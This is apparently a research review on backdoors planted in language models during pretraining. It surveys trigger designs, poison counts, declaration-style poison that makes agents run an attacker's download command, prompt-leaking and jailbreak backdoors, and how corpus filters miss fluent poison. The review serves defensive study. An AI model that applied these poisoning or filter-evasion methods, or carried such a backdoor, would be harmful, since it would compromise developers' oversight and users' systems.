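# How existing backdoor defences perform on language models poisoned during pretraining

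## Backdoors, training stages and what a defender is assumed to know

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model produce behaviour chosen by an attacker when a particular trigger appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means slipping documents into it. Much of that data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers have proposed many defences, but they have mostly tested them on backdoors they added themselves to a finished model with a short round of extra training. There is far less evidence on whether these defences find or remove backdoors that a model picked up during its original training.

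### A harmless example

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". They made each poisoned document by inserting the phrase at a random position in an ordinary text and replacing the next 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) with their German translation. A model trained on enough of these documents acquires the backdoor.

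Here the switch to German is the backdoor objective, meaning the behaviour the attacker wants. Other experiments use more harmful objectives: gibberish, compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse, or a fixed command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a string of ten rare punctuation marks as the trigger in some models, and in others any file path containing "anthropic", which a user's own request might include. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also lists triggers based on syntax or style rather than a particular string, such as a question reworded in mock-Shakespearean English.

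The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor behaviour appears. If a tester adds the Latin phrase to 200 English prompts and the model continues 180 of them in German, the ASR is 90%. Souly and colleagues also report clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model stays in English, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts with a phrase similar to the trigger. An attacker wants all three to be high, since a backdoor that activates without its trigger is easy to notice.

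ASR figures from different papers are often not comparable. Hu and colleagues report mainly Pass@32, which counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled answers shows the behaviour. They argue that a deployed system meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. That seems right for their threat, but it produces much larger numbers than a per-sample rate would. If each sample independently had a 1% chance of showing the behaviour, Pass@32 would be $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or about 28%. For gibberish, Souly and colleagues measure how much the trigger raises perplexity (roughly, how improbable the generated text is) instead of ASR, and treat a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

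### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first training stage and uses by far the most text. The model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. The result, called a base model, can continue any text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on example conversations to teach it the chat format and how to follow instructions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen earlier copy of the model.

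In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Hu and colleagues used a variant called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their rewards came from command-line tasks that a program can check. Clean post-training means that all of these later stages run on unpoisoned data.

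Some backdoors can be measured during pretraining, but others only after post-training. Souly and colleagues point out that a base model is supposed to continue a harmful text with more harmful text, so a backdoor for harmful compliance looks like ordinary behaviour until safety training has taught the model to refuse. Testing such a backdoor therefore requires finishing pretraining and then running post-training. Gibberish and the switch to German are abnormal at every stage, so a researcher can track them during pretraining. This is a good reason to study them, but they are not the backdoors that most safety-minded defenders have in mind.

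### Three ways of planting a backdoor

A *from-scratch pretraining backdoor* comes from poisoned documents in the corpus of a model that starts from random weights. In Hu and colleagues' version of this threat, the attacker can only add documents at random positions in the corpus, and has no access to the architecture, the clean data, the training settings or the chat template that the developer will later use.

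A *resumed-pretraining backdoor* starts from an existing checkpoint, a saved state of a partly or fully trained model. For the German switch, Souly and colleagues loaded the open 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model as it was after 71,000 of its original 143,000 training batches, restored the optimiser's saved state, and continued training with poisoned data mixed in. This reproduces part of real pretraining quite closely, but it leaves out everything before the checkpoint and usually most of what would have come after.

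A *fine-tuned backdoor* is added to a pretrained model by training it further on poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also did this, training the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. In another typical set-up, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) poisons SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and trains an existing base model on it. For comparison, it also uses BadEdit, which writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

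The literature does not use these names consistently, and a paper about "backdoored pre-trained models" is often about finished models that someone trained further. In *Patronus*, for example, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a defence for models that users download and adapt, and write that attackers inject the backdoors "during the pre-training phase". In their experiments, however, they downloaded 15 finished models, including BERT and RoBERTa, from the public repository Hugging Face. They inserted triggers at random positions in text sampled from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and trained the models to map each trigger to an output vector fixed in advance. This is closer to fine-tuning, though it could be called resumed pretraining because the text is general. The attacker writes the loss function, with one term for the backdoor and another for preserving normal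 behaviour, which someone who only posts documents on the web cannot do.

Surveys also apply the label "pre-training" to attacks on models that were already trained. Zhou and colleagues' table of attacks gives it as the phase for BadEdit on GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, and for MEGen on a Llama chat model, though both attacks edit existing models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the more accurate label "pre-tuning" for attacks that tamper with pretrained weights before a user fine-tunes them, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for "pretraining". The safest check is to look in the methods section for which weights the poisoned training started from. If they were downloaded, the experiment does not show what happens to a backdoor planted while training a model from scratch.

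### Poisoning rate and poison count

Papers describe the amount of poison either as a share of the training data (the poisoning rate) or as an absolute number of documents (the poison count). With $n$ poisoned documents of average length $L$ in a corpus of $T$ tokens, the rate is

$$r = \frac{nL}{T}.$$

The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train their 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train their 600-million-parameter model. The attacker's effort is the same in both cases, and the rate differs only because the larger model trained on more data.

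Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters because developers train larger models on more data. Souly and colleagues followed a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, poisoning 0.1% of the data for their 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,700 tokens each. They found instead that success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and that 250 were enough at every model size they tried. One attacker could far more plausibly publish 250 documents than 155,000.

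Document length complicates comparisons further. Hu and colleagues' lowest poisoning rate was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, which they give as 2,500 documents. That is 500,000 tokens, or about 200 per document. Their run had ten times as many poisoned documents as the 13-billion-parameter run and three times its poisoning rate, but only about a fifth more poisoned tokens. A claim that one attack needs "less poison" than another therefore means little unless its author specifies whether the measure is documents, tokens or poisoning rate.

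### What the defender knows and holds

Every defence rests on assumptions about the defender's position, and five of them come up again and again.

The first is knowledge of the objective. A developer worried about harmful compliance can name that behaviour in advance, then search for inputs that cause it or train against it, but few people would think to look for a sudden switch to German. A known-objective defence requires the defender to know the bad behaviour but not the trigger. This is a strong assumption, because an attacker can choose from an unlimited range of behaviours.

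Serious defences do not assume that the defender knows the trigger, because the defender could then try it and the problem would be nearly trivial. Some do assume the trigger has a particular form, such as a short run of tokens, so their search does not cover triggers based on style or topic.

The company that trained a model has access to the training data, while people who download the model do not. The company can search its corpus but may not know which documents are poisoned. A downloader typically has the weights and some clean text of their own. Zhao and colleagues assume a defender in this position, with full access to the weights, a small set of benign text, and no knowledge of the triggers, the target outputs, the poisoned data or even whether a backdoor exists.

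A clean reference model is a comparable model without the backdoor. If the backdoor was added by fine-tuning, the obvious candidate is the model before fine-tuning, and a defender who can obtain it can compare the two sets of weights. A backdoor planted during pretraining probably leaves no such model. When poison is scattered through the whole corpus, even early checkpoints have been trained on some of it, and a clean counterpart would require a second pretraining run on verified data. A defence that relies on a reference model may therefore look practical in the usual experiments but be unavailable when the poison entered during pretraining.

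Finally, methods that use gradients or internal activations need the model's weights. A customer who can use the model only through a paid interface does not have them.

The table groups defences by these assumptions. The boundaries are loose, and individual methods may need more or less than their row shows.

| Defence family | What the defender must know or hold | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
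| Corpus filtering | The training data before pretraining, and some idea of how poison differs from ordinary text | A smaller corpus; no information about a model already trained |
| Clean further training | The weights and clean training data; neither objective nor trigger | A changed model; no verdict on whether it had a backdoor |
| Trigger recovery with a known objective | The objective, and usually the weights | Candidate trigger strings, which the defender can test |
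| Targeted removal | The objective, usually as examples of the bad behaviour, and the weights | A changed model in which that behaviour should be rarer; the trigger may stay unknown |
| Methods that need no objective | Usually the weights and some clean text, sometimes a reference model; an assumption about the traces a backdoor leaves | A suspicion score, candidate triggers or a repaired model, depending on the method |

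Patronus, in the last row, does not require knowledge of the attacker's goal, but its search relies on triggered inputs clustering tightly together in the model's internal representations, far from clean inputs. The attacks in its experiments train the model to produce this clustering. When a model learns a backdoor from web documents, the ordinary next-token loss has no term that forces such a cluster to form. One may form anyway, but this would have to be measured.

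Guards at deployment work differently from all five families. Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's commands before they run, using sandboxes, lists of permitted operations or human confirmation, reasoning that the malicious command must eventually appear whatever the trigger was. Such guards may well be the most practical protection for an agent, but they leave the backdoor in the model and do not show the developer that it is there.

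### Why researchers use fine-tuning as a stand-in

Researchers usually study backdoors inserted during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, mainly because pretraining is expensive. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) reports that training the smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, took 184,320 GPU-hours. It estimates the cost at roughly 300,000 dollars, at consumer prices of 1.10 to 1.50 dollars an hour, and at more than 2.5 million dollars for the largest model. Studies also usually need more than one model. Souly and colleagues trained 72 from scratch, using three random seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, data and poison count. Fine-tuning needs only an existing model and a few thousand examples, so researchers can repeat it for each trigger and objective they want to test.

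Anwar and colleagues suggested fine-tuning set-ups, such as continued training from open checkpoints, as a possible proxy for pretraining. They did not claim that the proxy was valid. Their list of open research questions includes whether anyone could devise fine-tuning strategies that stand in for pretraining and use them to study poisoning and the defences against it.

Souly and colleagues have since partly answered this question for attacks. In from-scratch training, resumed pretraining and fine-tuning, they found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. This is encouraging for the proxy, but the comparison is not controlled, because the attacks aimed for gibberish in from-scratch training, a switch to German in resumed pretraining, and mainly harmful compliance in fine-tuning.

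Defences have to deal with the backdoor that training produces, and the evidence on this is less reassuring. In the resumed-pretraining experiments, three ways of mixing in the poisoned data all brought ASR close to 100%, but later clean training weakened the three backdoors at different rates. Souly and colleagues decline to generalise from three cases. Still, if backdoors with equal ASR can differ in durability when only the mixing schedule has changed, a matching ASR is not enough to show that a fine-tuned backdoor is a fair substitute for one learned from scratch.

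## The models that have been poisoned from scratch

To test a defence on a from-scratch pretraining backdoor, researchers must either pretrain a poisoned model or find a released one, and few groups have trained such models. The four experiments that supply most of the evidence used models with 135 million to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most of their backdoors are simple. In all four, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) instead examines whether a document posted on the web would reach the training data, by following injected web content through crawling, text extraction and filtering.

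### Gibberish, leaked prompts, jailbreaks and false beliefs

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the earliest of the four, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. They used the training code of OLMo, an open language model, to train models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from random weights. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. Poison inserted at random positions made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. They then turned every model into a chatbot with SFT and DPO on clean data.

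The poisoned documents looked like chat transcripts. An outside attacker would not know the developer's chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's), so Zhang and colleagues formatted the transcripts with the templates of five other models and never used their own chatbots' template.

Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, each in separate models. For the gibberish attack, the assistant in the transcripts replies with random characters whenever the user's message contains the trigger string. To measure success, they added the trigger to ordinary instructions and counted a reply as gibberish if another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave it a perplexity above 100. Poisoned chatbots produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the perplexity of their replies looked the same as for clean models.

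The prompt-leaking attack teaches the model to repeat whatever came before the trigger, which an attacker could use to steal a company's confidential instructions. Zhang and colleagues measured leakage as the longest sequence of tokens that the prompt and the reply share in the same order, divided by the prompt's length, and took the highest score from ten replies. Clean models also leak their prompts if asked cleverly enough, so the baseline was the leakage from clean models given a handcrafted extraction request. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than this baseline.

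The transcripts for the jailbreak attack pair a harmful request plus the trigger with a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and used a safety classifier to count unsafe replies. They found no consistent difference between poisoned and clean models.

The last attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor as defined here, and a defence that searches for triggers would have nothing to find. It makes the model favour one side of a comparison, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or California over Texas as the larger state. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs, and counted the attack as successful when the model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative. Poisoning shifted the models towards the attacker's answers for both kinds of pair.

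Every model was trained on the same amount of text, which is a weakness of the design. The smallest model had about 166 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 14, so differences between model sizes may be due to how thoroughly each model was trained. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of that size.

### Why a jailbreak backdoor is invisible in a base model

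The failed jailbreak is hard to interpret because nobody can measure such a backdoor until after post-training. A tester can see a backdoor only through the gap

$$\Delta = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{trigger}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{no trigger}).$$

For gibberish, the second term is close to zero in any working model, so $\Delta$ grows as soon as the model starts to learn the rule. For harmful compliance, the second term is already high in a base model. If it is 90%, even a perfectly learned backdoor could raise the rate by only ten percentage points, which a tester could easily miss or attribute to the wording of the prompt. $\Delta$ can become large only after safety training has lowered the second term.

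Measurements taken after safety training don't distinguish whether the model ever learned the backdoor from whether the backdoor survived that training. Zhang and colleagues show a poisoned base model starting to comply with a harmful request when the trigger is present, but a clean base model might have done the same. They also suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer.

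The trigger still had an effect, as the poisoned chatbots often responded to it with incoherent text where a clean chatbot replied normally. The safety classifier did not label this text as harmful, so a defender who checked only for harmful compliance would have passed these models as clean. This matters for known-objective defences because a model may end up with a different behaviour from the one the attacker intended.

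Souly and colleagues could track two objectives during pretraining, gibberish and a switch to German. They prefer the switch to German as a test case because the German text is still coherent, while gibberish is a general collapse of the model's output. The switch is also easy to score, since a program can recognise German however capable the model is. A harmfulness score tends to rise with the quality of the writing.

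A clean base model should not produce the malicious command in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but a poisoned one may not produce it either, because it has not yet learned the chat format of the tester's prompts. In their 4-billion-parameter models with a file-path trigger, Pass@32 after pretraining ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across three random seeds. After SFT on clean data, it was between 83.8% and 97.7% for all three. Finding nothing in a scan of the base model would therefore be weak evidence that the agent a developer later builds from it has no backdoor.

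### How many documents a backdoor needs

The best-known number in this literature, 250 poisoned documents, comes from Souly and colleagues. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text followed by the trigger and then randomly chosen tokens. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data, they also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual number of tokens.

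They then let each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. With 250 or 500 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, far above their threshold of 50. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The minimum presumably lies between 100 and 250, but they did not look for it. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at similar stages of their training.

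Zhang and colleagues' results on the gibberish attack are roughly compatible with this. They lowered the poisoning rate in tenfold steps and found a clear effect down to 0.001% of tokens, which is 1 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

Poisoning with 250 documents does not implant every backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five single-seed runs, which together covered both of their triggers and all three of their model sizes, and the finished agents never produced the malicious command. Their documents were much shorter, so 250 of them contain only about 50,000 tokens. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because four runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, gave a Pass@32 of between 0% and 1.4% after the full pipeline. The 1.4% corresponds to 0.07% of individual samples.

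The remaining explanations are that a specific command may be harder to learn than random noise, or that clean post-training may remove most of a weak backdoor before anyone measures it. Souly and colleagues measured their backdoors straight after pretraining. No experiment has separated the two explanations, so for now the 250-document result is best read as a finding about backdoors that make base models output gibberish. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used 0.1% poison, which for their most effective design is about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the 250 in that result.

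### Showing the behaviour or stating it as a fact

Hu and colleagues trained models with the Qwen3 architecture, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They then trained them to act as command-line agents, whose output runs as commands on the user's computer. Another language model wrote the poisoned documents, which covered 10,000 technical topics in many styles. Only the trigger and the command stayed the same across documents, which should push the models to learn the link between the two instead of memorising particular documents.

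The study compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Demonstration poison shows the behaviour in transcripts where the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant answers with the malicious command. Declaration poison describes the rule in ordinary prose, as though it were an established technical fact. One such document reads like a programmer's note on a routine repair and mentions in passing which command goes with which file path.

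The table gives Pass@32 in the finished agents at 0.1% poison, averaged over three seeds.

| Trigger and poison design | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, declaration | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary string, demonstration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string, declaration | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, demonstration | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Declaration poison is the most effective by a wide margin. Per-sample rates are lower but follow the same pattern. In the 4-billion-parameter agents with declaration poison, 50.9% of single samples contained the command when the ordinary trigger was used, compared with 1.8% for the rare trigger.

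Hu and colleagues suggest that transcripts teach a pattern of response, which clean chat training easily overwrites, while declarations teach something closer to a belief. Clean training shows the agent how to use its tools but does not contradict that belief. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. It also cannot be true of all transcripts, because Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor came from transcripts and survived SFT and DPO.

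The result raises doubts about existing tests of defences. Fine-tuned backdoors usually come from demonstrations, which pair an input containing the trigger with an output showing the bad behaviour. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments used demonstrations. If declarations change the model differently, a defence could do well on the usual fine-tuned backdoors and still fail on the most effective pretraining backdoor so far, but nobody has checked this.

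The evidence for a rise with model size is weaker than the table suggests. At 1.7 billion parameters, the three seeds behind the 51.9% average ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. In single-seed runs with 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, Pass@32 was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These runs used corpora of different sizes, and noise may explain the peak at 1.7 billion, but the results do not support a steady rise with model size.

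### Rare and ordinary triggers

A rare-string trigger almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. Hu and colleagues simulated this by adding a fragment containing the string, such as a chat message or log extract, to a harmless task. With an ordinary-string trigger, such as the "anthropic" paths, the attacker can wait for a user to mention one.

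The models learned this second trigger as a pattern. In the 4-billion-parameter models with declaration poison, Pass@32 after SFT was 92.0% on paths that appeared in no poisoned document and 92.2% on paths that did. A trigger-recovery method might therefore find one working path without revealing the pattern. A search that favours strange strings might miss even that path, because the paths look ordinary.

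Ordinary triggers appear about nine times as effective as rare ones in the table, but some of the difference probably comes from the tasks in the test prompts. The prompts with ordinary strings ask the model to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural thing to do. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues used file, log and process tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything.

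Clean models never produced the attacker's command on any prompt, so the poison is responsible for it. Hu and colleagues also tested whether poisoned models produce the command without the trigger, using general shell tasks and the rare-string prompts with the string removed. They do not describe a similar test with set-up requests that mention another company's path. The models may therefore have learned a broader rule than the attacker intended, such as producing the command for many kinds of set-up request. If so, a defence that found the broader rule would have identified the model's behaviour correctly, but a benchmark that scored it against the attacker's design would mark it wrong.

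### A behaviour that never appears in the corpus

In the three experiments above, someone with unlimited time could read the corpus and find the trigger next to the bad behaviour. That would not work against the method in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which has the benign purpose of letting a dataset's owner prove that somebody trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt $x$ of 256 random tokens and a secret response $y$ of one to ten random tokens. The model should learn to answer $x$ with $y$ although the corpus contains neither.

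The method relies on gradients. The gradient for a piece of text gives the direction in which a training step on that text would move the model's weights. Bouaziz and colleagues took a model they had already pretrained and searched for poison texts $z$ that maximise

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. When this cosine is high, a training step on $z$ moves the model in nearly the same direction as a step on the secret pair would. Text is discrete, so the search cannot adjust it smoothly. They instead optimised a probability distribution over tokens at each position and sampled the poison from the result. Finally, they scattered the poison through a corpus and trained new models on it from different random weights. These had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters and saw 5 to 10 billion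 tokens, of which less than 0.005% was poison.

They did not measure an ASR. They gave the model the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among its $\ell$ most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a model that had never seen the poison would get any one token right with probability $\ell/V$. For $\ell = 20$ and their vocabulary of 49,136, that is about 0.04%. If four secrets have one-token responses and all four tokens are in the top 20, the probability of this happening by chance is

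$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^4 \approx 3 \times 10^{-14}.$$

The 1.4-billion-parameter model, with four five-token responses, reached a p-value of about $10^{-55}$, which is overwhelming evidence that the poison had an effect but doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. The model would rarely produce a token in twentieth place.

The attacker also needs to know the tokenizer and something about the architecture, though the poison transferred between model sizes. Poison made with the 1.4-billion-parameter model even worked better on the 135-million-parameter model than poison made with a model of the same size. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training. Their poison reads as a jumble of words and simple filters catch it, so the attack is not yet practical against a careful developer. But it shows that a model can learn a backdoor without any example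 of that backdoor in its training data.

### Which models outsiders can test

Pretraining is expensive, so progress on defences depends largely on which poisoned models others release. *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of French-English models, is the most useful release. Its developers spread two language-switch triggers through the pretraining corpus, one for French and one for German, and published the poisoned models so that others could study detection and defences. The backdoors are harmless and easy to score. As with other language-switch backdoors, however, success against them would be only weak evidence that a defence works against backdoors that cause harmful compliance or malicious commands.

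Zhang and colleagues announced plans to release 105 checkpoints, covering seven poisoning settings at five model sizes, which would let a defender examine the same backdoor after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO. Their code is public in the repository *pretraining-poisoning*, but the repository is described only as a code release, so the weights may not be there. Hu and colleagues have also published code. Pretraining one of their 4-billion-parameter models, with a single seed and a single attack, took 4.5 days on 16 H200 processors, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. A 360-million-parameter model from Bouaziz and colleagues took 32 GPU-hours. Souly and colleagues decided not to release code or data, partly to avoid helping attackers, which is understandable but leaves defenders without the largest of the four sets of models.

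*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports more recent runs at four model sizes, with random and language-switching poison. The table below omits them because the paper's scaling curves plot perplexity on clean text, which shows how much the poison damages ordinary performance but not how reliably a trigger works.

| Experiment | Models and training data | Poison | Objective and trigger | Measure of success | Public release |
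|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604M to 7B parameters; 100B tokens | 0.1% of tokens; down to 0.0001% for gibberish | Gibberish, prompt leaking or jailbreak after a trigger string; biased beliefs with no trigger | Perplexity above 100; share of prompt leaked; unsafe replies; probability of the preferred answer | Code; 105 checkpoints announced |
| Souly and colleagues | 600M to 13B; 6B to 260B tokens | 100, 250 or 500 documents | Gibberish after a rare string | Rise in perplexity above 50 | No code or data |
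| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B to 4B; 100B tokens, fewer in some low-poison runs | 0.1% of tokens; down to 250 documents | Malicious command after a rare string or an ordinary file path | Pass@32 and per-sample rate | Code |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 135M to 1.4B; 5B to 10B tokens | Under 0.005% of tokens | Secret response to a prompt of 256 random tokens | Response tokens among the top predictions, with a p-value | Code promised with the paper |
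| *Gaperon* | Suite of French-English models | Spread through the pretraining corpus | Switch to French or German after a fixed sequence | Share of triggered texts that switch language | Poisoned models |

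## Filtering the pretraining corpus

Developers can first try to stop a backdoor by filtering poisoned documents out of the corpus before pretraining. The researchers who trained the poisoned models added their poison after filtering. Hu and colleagues, for example, mixed theirs into FineWeb, a public corpus that its developers had already filtered. An attacker on the open web, by contrast, has to get poisoned documents past the filters, and only those that remain can teach the model the backdoor.

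### How a corpus filter works

Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program extracts the main text of each page and discards menus and other clutter. A filter then scores each document and drops any that fail a score threshold.

One common score is perplexity. A language model reads a document of $N$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and computes

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big).$$

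Random characters have very high perplexity, and fluent prose has low perplexity. A quality classifier is a model trained on examples to rate how useful a page is. Simpler rules check a document's length or the share of its words that contain a letter. Duplicate detection compares short word sequences across documents and keeps one copy of any documents that nearly match. All of these filters look for anomalies, and the developer doesn't need to know what an attacker wants.

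Other filters are known-objective defences, which look for forbidden content, such as dialogues in which an assistant helps with a crime, or commands that download and run a script. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, recommends combining both approaches by removing near-duplicates and anomalies as well as known triggers and payloads (the outputs the attacker wants, such as the malicious command). The two approaches fail against different kinds of poison, so they are worth testing separately.

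### What ordinary web filters remove

Graf and colleagues measured how much poison gets through a real pipeline in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. In stored copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with poison averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the injected comments.

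They then applied the filters behind Dolma 3, a recent version of OLMo's training corpus. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language rules kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. The probability that an attempted injection reaches the corpus is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times (0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471) \approx 0.13\%.$$

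At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus must try to post comments on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. They may be underestimating the difficulty. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment systems accepted comments without an account, and sites may block bots in ways that stored pages don't show.

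The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of page with its original comments. The filters score whole pages, and a short comment barely changes the score, so they hardly detect the poison. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters. The revised comments did not survive significantly more often, so attackers may have little control over whether a comment gets through.

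Poison that fills a whole document gives a filter more evidence to detect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested text and code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds AI crawlers fluent material with deliberate errors. This material is not a backdoor, because it has no trigger, but the service's developer intends it for training data. The table compares how much Poison Fountain text and ordinary text survived the paper's reconstructions of three public pipelines.

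| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The DCLM pipeline removed nearly all of the poison, but also nearly all of the other text. Run alone, its quality classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for most of the poison removed, and it removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation. On code, the StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's files and 95.0% of unfiltered GitHub files.

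These results matter for the declaration poison of Hu and colleagues, much of which imitates changelogs, runbooks and manual pages. They argue that such poison is hard to filter because it is ordinary text with no chat template to search for, but they don't report testing a filter on it. FineWeb's filters might have removed much of it simply because it looks like technical documentation. That defence would be fragile, because an attacker can change the format. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues generated nonsense pages and found that ending each paragraph with a full stop raised their survival rate under FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

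### Anomaly filters and fluent poison

Bouaziz and colleagues report the clearest success for an anomaly filter. They ran an NVIDIA quality classifier on their poisoned data, and it rated every poisoned text as low quality. The test is unusually relevant because the same poison had worked on models trained from scratch. The paper does not report how many clean documents the classifier would reject at the same threshold.

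They also claim that a perplexity filter would catch the poison, but the evidence is weaker. The poison's average perplexity under an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 8.6, which is not obviously high. Without a figure for clean text under the same model, it is unclear whether a threshold would separate poison from clean text.

Fluent poison can have lower perplexity than clean text, so a perplexity filter can remove a larger share of the clean text than of the poison. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for harmless ones. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned samples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than deleting samples at random. Both experiments used data for later training stages, so the exact rates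 may not carry over to web text. The underlying problem probably will, because text written by one language model tends to be predictable to another, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the poison for Hu and colleagues.

A filter that scores whole documents by perplexity can miss a rare trigger. Suppose a 1,000-token document has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker replaces ten tokens with a trigger whose tokens each have a probability of about 1 in 160,000 under the model. The document's perplexity rises only to about 22, because the other 990 tokens dominate the average. A filter could score short passages instead, but it would then also flag more names, code and typing errors.

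Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran their filters on three published backdoor datasets and on the clean original of each. The datasets were for classifying film reviews, completing code and training a chatbot on preferences, so none was designed for pretraining. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. The rare-word trigger in the film reviews reduced survival by 3.4 points, entirely because of a perplexity filter that the three web pipelines do not use.

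Duplicate detection is only useful against attackers who reuse text. In the same study, one generator reused its pages, so 179 captures in Common Crawl contained only 55 distinct documents. Two others wrote new text for each address or request, and only 16 of their 525 captures were duplicates. Duplicate detection should also fail against the documents of Hu and colleagues, because they are varied.

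### Searching for a known payload

A model has to see the same association many times to learn a backdoor with a fixed payload, so the payload recurs across the poisoned documents. This repetition is a weakness even when the documents are fluently written. For example, every malicious download command in Hu and colleagues' poisoned data contains the same web address.

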